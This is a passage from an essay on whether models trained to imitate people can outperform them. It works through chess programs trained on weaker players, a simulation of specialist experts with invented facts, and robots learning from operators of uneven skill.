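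An office assistant has a simpler safeguard, because a worker can refuse a suggestion. A support agent who spots a bad reply writes a better one, and the chat continues much like the chats in the training data. If a person checks every step in the example above and replaces four out of five slips with the right action, slips get through in 0.2% of steps instead of 1%, and the expected number of wrong steps in a task of 100 falls from 37 to about 9. The person may also notice and fix an earlier mistake, which would reduce the number further.

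This only helps if the person can recognise a bad suggestion and has time to reject it. Beginners are the least able to recognise one. The pole-balancing recordings contain about 50 decisions for each simulated second, too many for anyone to approve one by one, so a clone that flies a plane or balances a pole has to recover from its own mistakes.

### Using clones to coach people

Michie also wanted to use models of skill to teach people. Michie and Michie (1998), in *Simulator-mediated acquisition of a dynamic control skill*, discuss a coach for people learning skills such as pole balancing on a simulator. They argue that the coach must tell learners what to do next, what to watch for and what went wrong. The support assistant's suggested replies cover only what to do next, and the AI coach for loan sellers concentrated on what went wrong.

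Nechyba and Xu, in *Human Skill Transfer*, tried something similar with one learner. About 20 people had attempted to balance a simulated pole by moving a mouse, and only five had kept it balanced for more than 30 seconds. The researchers trained neural networks on recordings of those five. They then asked Zipo, their name for a man who had failed repeatedly, to practise while the screen showed what a network would do at each moment.

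Zipo tried several networks and chose one trained on a person called Curly, because the pushes it recommended were small and smooth. After he had practiced for an hour, the researchers turned the advice off. He could then balance the pole almost indefinitely, stopping only when he lost patience or his eyes got tired.

The experiment had only one learner and no control group, so it can't show how much of this he would have achieved in an hour of practice alone. But unlike the support study, it properly tested the learner without the assistant and compared his new method with those of the experts. During a long run without advice, Zipo's pushes were closest to what Curly's networks recommended, with an average error of 2.96, compared with 3.23 to 6.95 for networks trained on the other four. The gap between Curly and the next closest is small, and Zipo may have chosen Curly's network because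 it already suited him. Even so, this is more direct evidence of one person's method reaching another through a model than any of the workplace trials provide.

Zipo also preferred the networks to a controller derived from mathematics. Nechyba and Xu explain that this controller required more precision and faster reactions than a person has. A model that copies people has an advantage as a teacher because at least one person has been able to do what it recommends.

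But advice from a skilled source doesn't help everyone. In *Learning and understanding human skill*, Urbančič (2001) had six volunteers practise controlling a simulated crane 200 times each, then let them compare methods and try another 50 times. The advice came from the other learners, not from a model. Two of the six improved significantly. One cut his best time from 76 seconds to 57, and credited the whole improvement to a single number he hadn't known. Another volunteer, who hadn't yet developed a consistent method, found the advice confusing and didn't improve at all.

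In a second experiment, with a physical model of a crane, one volunteer didn't benefit because he was already too used to his own method. Urbančič concludes that a coach needs to know how the learner currently understands the task, since the same advice can come too early for one person and too late for another. An assistant that looks only at the customer's messages has no information about how the worker understands the task.

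## Chess programs that outplay the people they copied

Goldberg's equations improved on individual psychologists by removing each one's inconsistency. A workplace assistant copies hundreds of people at once. Chess provides the clearest test of copying many people because online players have ratings, the record of a game includes everything on the board, and a program can play alone against opponents of known strength.

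In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess programs only on the games of weaker players, and two of the programs played better than anyone they had copied. The researchers also worked out mathematically when this can happen.

### Why a faithful copy can't beat its best source

Suppose there are *k* sources, and source *i* takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability π<sub>i</sub>(*a*|*s*). Each situation in the records went to a source picked at random. With unlimited data, training by maximum likelihood gives the model the average of the sources' probabilities:

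π<sub>mix</sub>(*a*|*s*) = [π<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*s*) + … + π<sub>k</sub>(*a*|*s*)] / *k*

A reward measures how good each action is, and *R* is the average reward over all the situations in a test. Transcendence then means

*R*(model) > max[*R*(source 1), …, *R*(source *k*)]

A model that acts with exactly the probabilities in π<sub>mix</sub> can't meet this condition. As with the three support agents, copying the mixture amounts to picking a source at random each time, so the model's expected reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which can't be higher than the best source's reward. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

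### Low temperature as a vote

A model doesn't have to use its probabilities as they stand. Sampling at a temperature τ gives each action a probability proportional to

π<sub>mix</sub>(*a*|*s*)<sup>1/τ</sup>

At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards 0, the model comes closer to always choosing the most probable action. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit.) In the first version of the example with three support agents, the mixture gives the right reply 56.7% of the time and the expert 90%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the model's rate to 77%, and 0.25 raises it to 96%, above the expert's rate.

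Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most probable action beats the best source, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold, and that otherwise no such threshold exists. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, though the winning action needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. Each source in effect splits one vote among the actions according to how often it would take them.

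They then prove that the vote succeeds in two cases. In the first, a single source knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. For example, if a chess position has 30 legal moves and a player who knows the best one moves at random 80% of the time, the player makes the best move 22.7% of the time and each of the others 2.7% of the time. A model that always makes this player's most common move would be right every time, though the player is wrong more than three times in four. In the second case, each source is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. The guesses spread evenly over all the actions, so the one source who knows the best action decides the vote.

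Both proofs assume that errors are spread evenly, so no wrong answer can collect many votes. Real people favour particular mistakes, but the vote can still pick the right move if they favour different ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sources. Each makes the right move 45% of the time and one particular wrong move 55% of the time, but their wrong moves differ. Copying either source's most common move would always be wrong. In an equal mixture of the two, the right move wins with 45% of the votes, against 27.5% for each wrong move.

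If both sources favour the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model worse, and chess players do share mistakes. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine programs that each predict the moves of players at one level. In one of their examples, the programs predict that players rated up to about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a vote among those players would choose that move.

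### Training on weaker players only

Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess site that hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with only 5% of players below 1000, so the first model learned from some of the weakest players on the site.

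The models, called ChessFormers, have 50 million parameters each, which is small for a language model. They learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without a picture of the board, a list of rules or player ratings. If a model couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, the rating for the model capped at 1000 is about 1450.) At a temperature of 1, neither beat its cap. The model capped at 1500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent scores about 76% against them, and a player rated 450 points higher scores about 93%.

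Each rating is based on 300 games, 100 against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches possible moves. The researchers had first rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play the Maia programs on Lichess. A 1500-rated player would lose most games against the two higher levels, so much of the information comes from the 100 games against the lowest. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a newer chess program, puts the margin of error for 100 games at about 70 points. The Stockfish ratings had margins of 45 to 59 points. Even together, these errors are too small to explain a lead of 200 points, let alone 450.

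Results against people would be better evidence, and the Maia programs provide some. The weakest learned from 12 million games between players rated 1100 to 1199, and it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Lichess has listed it at 1502 for rapid games and 1459 for blitz, which is faster. Anderson and colleagues explain that playing it is like facing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

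A separate team, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), found a smaller lead in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. In their trial of 7,483 blitz games with 2,412 people, the Maia programs performed at 1251 against opponents rated about 1100. The trial also tested the team's own program, Allie, which takes a rating as an input. With that rating matched to its opponents' and moves sampled at a temperature of 1, Allie performed at 1134 against the same level of opponent, which is about what the averaging proof predicts for a faithful copy. Results from games against people therefore support the theory but leave the size of the advantage uncertain.

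### Fewer blunders, not better ideas

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games between the model capped at 1000, playing at near-zero temperature, and the lowest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the model's moves, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and another 100 at 0.75, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

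| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top three | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chance was 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of it came from a small number of positions, some with gains of over 5 points. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make a mistake that loses the game. The vote changes little in a quiet position, but it helps a lot when one move loses the queen and most players would have seen the danger. The model made about 38 moves a game, so a small average gain per move can add up to a large difference in rating.

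Even at near-zero temperature, the model failed to choose Stockfish's top move in seven out of ten positions. It beat the players it copied by avoiding their individual blunders. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

The experiment also doesn't match the theory exactly. By about move 15, most games have reached a position that appears nowhere else in the data, with only one recorded move to count. The model has to generalise from similar positions, so the "vote" is among players who never faced the same board. The model also chooses its moves one character at a time. If 40% of players would push a certain pawn, 30% would make one knight move and 30% would make another, the most probable first character is the N for knight, even though the pawn move is the most popular.

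### Why did the third model fail?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated up to 1500 aren't diverse enough. In their words, a 1000-rated player may be a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. As players improve, they make fewer random errors, and their remaining mistakes come from a shared lack of knowledge, which a vote among them can't correct.

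They tested this by measuring how much players' choices vary in common positions, using entropy scaled from 0, when everyone makes the same move, to 1, when every legal move is equally popular. Average entropy fell as the cap rose, as the explanation predicts. However, the calculation uses only positions that occur more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, so it covers mainly openings and endgames. Better players also know more standard openings, which would lower entropy there whether or not their later mistakes were alike. With only three models and one failure, almost anything that changes with the cap could have caused the failure.

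One alternative is that the models were too small. The third model could learn from all the players the second could, plus stronger ones, yet it didn't get past about 1500, where the successful models stopped. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690. It won 64% of its games against Stockfish's level 0, which he rates at about 1300, so it was playing at roughly 1400. Its Lichess rating might have been higher, since the two scales differ. But Karvonen considers the players it learned from stronger than the model, which suggests that 50 million parameters may not be enough to copy a 1700-rated player at any temperature.

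Another possibility is that strong players look ahead and imitators don't. Jacob, Wu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the Maia programs in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). The weakest programs outplay the people they copy, but as the players in the training data get stronger, the programs improve much less than the players do. The program trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to fall short of them, except in bullet games, where players have little time to think. (Anderson and colleagues had written that every Maia plays above its band.) The exception for bullet is hard to explain by a lack of diversity or by the size of the model, but it is what one would expect if the program lacks the players' planning.

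Allie's results support the same conclusion. When it was set to a rating of 2500 and always made its most probable move, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated about 2500. It reached 2528 when the researchers added a search that looks further ahead in positions where a person would think longer. The search relied on Allie's estimates of who would win, learned from the results of human games. So the human records contained enough information for play at that level, but Allie didn't reach it by predicting the next move alone.

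Badanin's newer model also gained little from learning from stronger players. It has 210 million parameters and was trained on a billion games between players rated 1800 or more. Without search, it was rated 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or more raised its rating to only 1890.

I find planning the most convincing explanation for the strongest players, but at 1500 a lack of capacity seems just as likely. Training larger models on the same capped games would help separate the two. If a larger model also stopped at 1500, size would not be the problem, and researchers could then compare models trained on fast and slow games.

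### Working out how strong the player is

The averaging proof treats each situation separately, but in a game the earlier moves are evidence about who is playing. Suppose half the players in the records are strong and make the right move 90% of the time, while the rest make it 40% of the time. At the start of a game, a faithful model makes the right move 65% of the time. After three right moves in a row, the player is probably strong, and the model's rate rises to 86%. After three wrong moves, it falls to 40%.

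This alone doesn't let the model beat its best source. When it plays a whole game from the start, its own early moves set the level for the rest. This has the same effect as picking one player at random and imitating that player throughout, so its results still average out across the players. If someone else supplies the opening moves instead, the model continues at the level those moves indicate.

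Karvonen found evidence that chess models estimate players' skill. He trained models on 16 million games without giving them the players' ratings. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as its input, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained model with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so a fair amount of the information is easy to get from the text of the game, but training clearly improved the probe's accuracy.

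A probe can show that the model contains the information, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this difference to the model's internal numbers, or subtracted it from them, while the model played. The table shows the larger model's win rate over 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0.

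| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill difference added | Skill difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row, where games began with 20 random moves, is more interesting. These games look as if two terrible players had played them, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skilled. The unchanged model then played terribly too. Adding the skill difference recovered about half of the lost performance, with no further training. Some of the remaining loss presumably occurred because random positions are unfamiliar to the model. The large drop in performance from subtracting the skill difference is weaker evidence, since many kinds of interference would make a model play worse, though Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves were still legal.

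An office assistant that only imitated could have the same problem with novices who open a chat clumsily.

Telling the model the player's rating avoids the guesswork. The Maia researchers first used this quality label to sort the games, training one program for each of nine rating bands. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that each program was best at predicting players in or near its own band. The programs for the 1100 and 1900 bands choose the same move in 65% of positions, so weak and strong players make the same decision most of the time.

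Later versions use a single model and take the rating as an input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how this works in Maia-3. (Maia-3 uses a design called *Chessformer* (2026), which is different from the ChessFormer models above.) The model learns one list of numbers for weak play and another for strong play, and mixes them for any rating *k*:

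*e*<sub>k</sub> = γ·*e*<sub>weak</sub> + (1 − γ)·*e*<sub>strong</sub>, where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

A setting of 1500 is therefore 70% weak and 30% strong. Someone could enter a higher rating than any player has ever had, but Allie's result at 2500 shows that a model doesn't necessarily play at the level of its setting.

### What a model set to play badly still knows

A model set to a low rating might lack the knowledge needed for good moves, or it might have that knowledge and not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, investigated this in Maia-2, an earlier model that also takes ratings as inputs. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

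Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. So when the model did not respond to a threat to its queen, information about the threat was usually still in its activations.

The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a choice of move. In the lowest band of settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It rose to 80.0% even when they retrained the layer using only the numbers the model produces at its highest setting. But each retrained layer specialised in one concept, and on positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. The concepts also cover only what is on the board now, not plans several moves ahead, and the ability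 to make such plans may be what imitators of strong players lack.

This wasn't a case of transcendence, because Jiao and colleagues trained the new layers on the best moves. A user could already have got those moves from Maia-2 by choosing its highest rating.

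## Simulated specialists who each know a part

Chess players differ in their skill at a single game, but office agents can also differ in which subjects they know. One agent may be good at payroll and poor at bank transfers, while a colleague is the reverse. A model that learned from both might beat either just by following the right one on each subject. This is hard to test with real records because nobody knows exactly what each person knew, so Abreu and colleagues invented a set of facts and chose which ones each simulated expert would know.

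The experiment started with a network of real facts, in which a language model replaced every name with a fictional one. The resulting network has about 25,000 people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Each simulated expert has its own copy, in which some facts are wrong because they name a different person or place of the same type. The experts write paragraphs from their own copies, and a small language model trains on those paragraphs. The model is then tested on completing sentences like the one about Glimmerhold, and only the exact answer counts.

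### A hundred unreliable experts

The first experiment tested denoising. All the experts knew the same share of the facts and made errors independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model scored over 80% when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it scored about as well as a single expert, as the averaging proof by Zhang and colleagues predicts.

These experts always repeat the same mistakes, so a model of one expert would score 20% at any temperature. A model of one of Goldberg's psychologists could remove some errors because the psychologists were inconsistent, but here the improvement comes entirely from having many experts. Suppose that no two experts ever give the same wrong answer, and that ties are settled at random. The right answer then wins whenever at least two experts know the fact, which has a 62% chance of happening among ten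 experts. Including ties, a vote among three experts would be right 23% of the time, a vote among ten 65%, and a vote among 100 almost always.

A support firm with thousands of agents has plenty of voters, but they learn from the same manual and trainers, so a mistake in the manual could turn up in everyone's chats.

### Experts who write about what they know

In the second experiment, on skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and made each expert better at some areas than others. On average, an expert knew 10% of all the facts in one version and only 1% in another. A setting called α controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who is right about a share *s* of an area writes down each fact in it with probability

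α·*s* + (1 − α)

At α = 0, experts write about everything, whether or not they know about it, while at α = 1, an expert who knows nothing about an area never mentions it. Abreu and colleagues tried values from 0.8 to 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts the model got nearly every fact right, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on experts staying quiet about areas they don't know. Suppose each expert knows an area either perfectly or not at all. The table shows what share of the sentences about a fact would be right.

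| α | 10% of experts know the area | 1% of experts know the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If everyone else shares one misconception, the right answer is the most common only when it makes up more than 50% of the answers. That requires an α of about 0.89 when a tenth of the experts know the area and about 0.99 when a hundredth do. If the wrong answers are scattered, a share of 5% can be enough to make the right answer the most common. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but they don't describe giving the non-experts the same wrong answers. Some of the model's success at the lower values of α may therefore be due to denoising.

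They also prove what has to be true for a faithful copy of two experts, *a* and *b*, to beat both. Let *r*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) be how well expert *a* does on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) the share of the records on that question that *a* wrote. Then, on average over the test questions,

[*r*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) − *r*<sub>b</sub>(*x*)] · [*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*)] > 0

In words, the expert who is better at a question must tend to have written more of the records about it.

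Suppose payroll and bank transfers come up equally often. Ana gets 90% of payroll questions and 50% of transfer questions right, and Ben does the opposite, so both average 70%. If each wrote half the records on each subject, the expression is zero and a faithful copy also scores 70%. If each wrote 80% of the records on their better subject, the expression is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, beating both agents without labels or a low temperature. The proof that a faithful copy can't beat its best source doesn't apply here, because it depends on every source being equally likely to meet each situation.

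Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. Suppose Ana instead gets 90% right on payroll and 80% on transfers, while Ben gets 50% and 90%, and each wrote 60% of the records on their better subject. The expression is still positive, at 0.05, but the copy scores 80%, below Ana's average of 85%, because Ben's payroll replies lower its score more than his transfer replies raise it. If each had written 90% of the records on their better subject, the copy would score 87.5%.

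### Who got which chats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the support firm assigned chats by availability, so a payroll question was no more likely to reach an agent who was best at payroll than any other agent. Agents also had to answer whatever questions they were assigned. In the simulation's terms, α was close to 0, far outside the range that Abreu and colleagues tested.

If every agent's share of the records is the same on all subjects, a faithful copy can't beat the best agent, for the same reason as in the chess proof. Judging by how the firm assigned chats, selection by subject was probably weak there, which makes the "top performer" flag and the outcome labels more important. Neither study tests this inference.

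Using the flag to give a top agent's chats extra weight raises that agent's share on every subject, including the agent's weak ones. In the last example, flagging Ana would move a faithful copy towards her 85% but never past it. Outcome labels can restore some selection by subject, because solved payroll chats come mostly from people who are good at payroll. If Ana and Ben from the first example handled equal numbers of payroll chats and the developer kept only the solved ones, Ana would have written 64% of the remaining chats, and many of the wrong replies would be gone.

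A simulation in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (Yu, Kaushik and Thompson, 2026) shows how much it can help to label who did what in the training data. The model learned from 100,000 routes across a grid where some squares carried a penalty. Novices walked through these squares until an expert stepped in. When only 500 routes came from an expert alone, a model trained without markers showing whether a novice or an expert was acting almost never found the best route in places where a novice would go wrong. Its success rose only in proportion to the share of expert routes, as expected if the model averaged novices and experts. With the markers, and a prompt asking for the expert, the model found the best route about 30% of the time.

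That model failed completely if the prompt left out the marker. The support developer's weighting avoids this weakness because nobody has to ask for a top agent's reply. But weighting needs more expert data. To make 0.5% of the records count for half the mixture, a developer would have to weight each of them 199 times as much as each of the others.

There may still have been some selection by subject at the support firm. Agents differed in which topics they had handled most, and someone who happened to get many tax questions would have written more of the records on tax and probably become better at it. Customers also asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, so some hard questions may have reached more senior staff. But an agent who is lost may send more messages than one who solves the problem quickly. If the developer treated each message as a training example, the records on a subject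 could come disproportionately from the people who were worst at it.

The firm could test this by sending payroll questions to its best payroll agents for a few months, and doing the same for other subjects. A model trained without labels on those chats should then beat one trained on the same number of chats assigned to whichever agent was available.

### Questions that no expert could answer

The third experiment tested skill generalization. Each expert knew one subject area and made no errors. The test questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, took two steps to answer. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, so neither could answer alone. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had to name the award without first naming the screenwriter.

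The model learned nearly all of the single facts, but this wasn't enough for it to answer two-step questions that no single expert could answer. It also trained on two-step questions that one expert could answer, and its accuracy on the others rose steadily with the number of these examples. With all 80,000, it reached 34%, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type, so the gain from combining facts is modest.

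Abreu and colleagues explain why more examples should help. A model could memorise the answer to each two-step question, or it could store every single fact once and look things up twice. Memorising needs one entry per example. Looking things up twice needs one entry per fact, plus some fixed cost κ for the procedure. A learner that prefers the smaller solution will therefore combine facts once

number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + κ

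Here the condition compares 80,000 with 54,500 plus κ, so it holds unless κ is above 25,500. Yet the model got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Either the procedure is hard for a network to learn, or training doesn't reliably find the smallest solution.

Specialisation also makes suitable examples scarce. If three facts each link a film to the same screenwriter, and four more facts describe that person, they combine into 3 × 4 = 12 two-step questions. An expert who knows all seven facts can supply all 12 as examples, but if one expert knows only the film facts and another only the biographical ones, neither can supply any.

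Rewording the paragraphs of single facts raised accuracy to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that doing so turns the problem into skill selection, because each step has an expert who can answer it.

Two later experiments suggest that the examples may not teach a general ability to combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about 100,000 invented people but gave two-step examples for only some of them. With the best mix of examples, a model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. It correctly answered only about 1% of two-step questions about everyone else, though it got 82% of the single facts about them right.

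Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that the second step is the obstacle. Their model could use a fact as the second step only if that fact had already been the second step of a training example. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it on. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up that fact, which the second step requires. Running the information through the same layers twice largely solved the problem. Abreu and colleagues could check whether their 34% came mainly from questions whose second fact had already been a second step in training.

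So an employer who trains a model on chats from a payroll specialist and a tax specialist may not get one that can handle questions requiring both specialists' knowledge. Chats in which someone worked through such questions would be more useful.

Newer models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions about real facts without writing out its reasoning, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested large open models with reasoning switched off. Three of the largest combined two facts from memory 37 to 64% of the time, and every time when the facts were in the prompt. The support assistant was built on GPT-3, which is older than GPT-4, so it probably rarely combined facts this way. An assistant that reasons in writing with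 the right manual pages in its prompt has a far easier task.

### Invented facts and workplace skill

With invented facts, a model can be scored against every one of its sources. But each fact is already in words and has one exact answer, so learning it involves no tacit knowledge. A model could pass all three of these tests and still be unable to choose a good question in a support chat, where each question changes what the customer says next.

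At high values of α, the simulated experts rarely write about subjects they know little about, whereas a real novice may be confidently wrong. This probably makes selection look easier than it would be with workplace records.

Invented facts may make generalization look harder than it is. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the two was real. A workplace assistant already knows a lot about tax, software and business, so it may combine a firm's own facts with that knowledge more easily than it combines two of the firm's facts.

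Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery. In all three experiments, the right answer was either in the records or followed from two facts recorded there. None of the experiments tests whether a model can find a better way of working that nobody in the records had used.

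## Robots taught by people of unequal skill

Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts only had to state facts, whereas steering a robot arm takes skill that people would struggle to put into words. Success is still easy to measure, for example by checking whether a nut ended up on its peg. Researchers can also record people of known skill, leave some people's recordings out of the training data and see how the robot's success rate changes.

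### Leaving out the weakest operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, released a set of recordings called robomimic. Six people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 runs of every task. All the runs succeeded, but the weaker operators took longer. In one task, Square, the arm must pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod.

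The researchers trained several kinds of program on different mixtures of these runs. Plain behavioural cloning bases each movement only on the current situation. A second version has a memory, so it also uses the last few moments.

| Operators whose Square runs the robot copied | Runs | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Experienced and adequate | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
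| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced only | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced only | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Removing the two inexperienced operators from the full set raised the success rate of plain cloning by 4 percentage points and lowered that of cloning with memory by 4. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The effect is clearer in the smaller sets, where adding the inexperienced operators' 100 runs to the experienced operators' 100 lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 12 points and raised that of cloning with memory by 7.

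Memory may help because the program can tell from the last few movements what kind of operator it is imitating. Without memory, it has to mix everyone's habits at every moment. But people also act on what happened a moment ago, and only a program with memory can copy that, so comparing programs with and without memory doesn't isolate the effect of mixed skill.

Every recorded run succeeded, so on this measure a robot could match the people it copied but not surpass them.

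### Keeping or weighting the best runs

The simplest way to handle demonstrations of mixed quality is to train on only the best ones, minimising the usual penalty, −log π(*a*|*s*), over those alone. For example, suppose the nut is tilted above the rod, and the operator can either realign it or push down. An experienced operator realigns it 90% of the time and an inexperienced one 30%. If both recorded this situation equally often, a robot that accurately copies their combined data realigns the nut 60% of the time, while one that accurately copies only the experienced operator does so 90% of the time.

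Weighting is a milder version. Each demonstration *i* gets a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and training minimises

Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>·[−log π(*a*<sub>i</sub>|*s*<sub>i</sub>)] / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. If the experienced operator's runs count three times as much as the other's, the robot realigns the nut (3 × 90 + 30) / 4 = 75% of the time. Filtering does better in this situation, at 90%, but weighting keeps the inexperienced operator's examples of situations the experienced one never encountered.

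Both methods need a measure of quality. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposes one that takes ten seconds to compute for a whole dataset. It adds up the strength of all the frequencies in the arm's movement, on the theory that clumsy people make more abrupt corrections. Dropping the worst-scoring half of the recordings raised average success from 58% to 74% over eight experiments. Most of the gain came from recordings by 15 untrained people, where the average rose from 25% to 55%, while on robomimic it rose only from 90.5% to 93.5%.

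Five residents of a retirement facility also recorded 15 to 20 runs each to teach a robot to open a microwave. Dropping 40% of the runs raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, but each robot made only 20 attempts, so the figure for any one person is rough.

The score turns out to measure something simpler than smoothness. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show that it equals

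*T*² × (average squared distance of the arm from the origin)

where *T* is the number of recorded positions. A run that takes twice as long at similar distances therefore scores four times as high. Shuffling the positions into a random order wouldn't change the score at all, so it can't tell a smooth path from a jerky one. On Square, it ranks runs almost exactly as their length does.

The length of a run is still a good guide to the operator's skill here. When Xu and colleagues kept the shortest quarter of the Square runs, 60 of the 75 came from experienced operators and only three from inexperienced ones. Yet the robot trained on that quarter did no better than one trained on a random quarter.

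| Square runs kept | Shortest runs | Random runs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 225 | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Good selection helped at the middle size, but none of the filtered sets tested was clearly better than using all the runs. The best filtered set kept three quarters of the runs and reached 82.4%. Compared with using all of them, its margin of error ranges from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6.

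At first, a filter seemed to raise the robot's score by 10 points, from 76.7% to 86.7%. But Xu and colleagues had tested each robot at many stages of training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result, which luck tends to inflate. When they tested only the final version, with 200 attempts, the filtered robot scored 79.5% and the unfiltered one 80.5%. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported the best of many tests, which is another reason to give little weight to their 4-point differences.

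Filtering seems to help when a dataset is large or consists mostly of poor demonstrations. In *ATHENA* (2026), it made little difference with a pool of 150 demonstrations but raised the success rate from 36.3% to 48.3% with a mixed pool of 1,650. With small datasets, repairing a demonstration can be better than dropping it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) covers runs in which the arm did one task and the written instruction named another. The success rate was 73.8% with the runs left alone, 78.8% after removing those that a detector flagged, and 90.0% after correcting the flagged runs' instructions.

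### Asking for a good result

Return conditioning keeps all the data and includes each run's result in what the model is shown. Training minimises −log π(*a*|*s*, result), and the user then asks for a good result. With enough data, the model learns

π(*a*|*s*, success) = π(*a*|*s*) × P(success|*s*, *a*) / P(success|*s*)

so an action becomes more probable if it led to success more often than usual. In the example of the tilted nut, suppose 80% of runs succeed after the operator realigns it and 20% after a push. Of 200 recordings, 120 show realigning and 80 show pushing, and 96 and 16 of these go on to succeed. A model that someone asks for success will realign the nut 96 / 112 = 86% of the time, although nobody told it which operator was experienced.

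It will also push 14% of the time, because some pushes succeeded by luck. It succeeds in 71% of attempts, compared with 56% for a faithful copy of both operators and 74% for the experienced operator. A program that worked out the value of each action and always chose the better one would succeed 80% of the time, more often than either operator. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do this by learning from the outcomes of recorded runs, without new practice.

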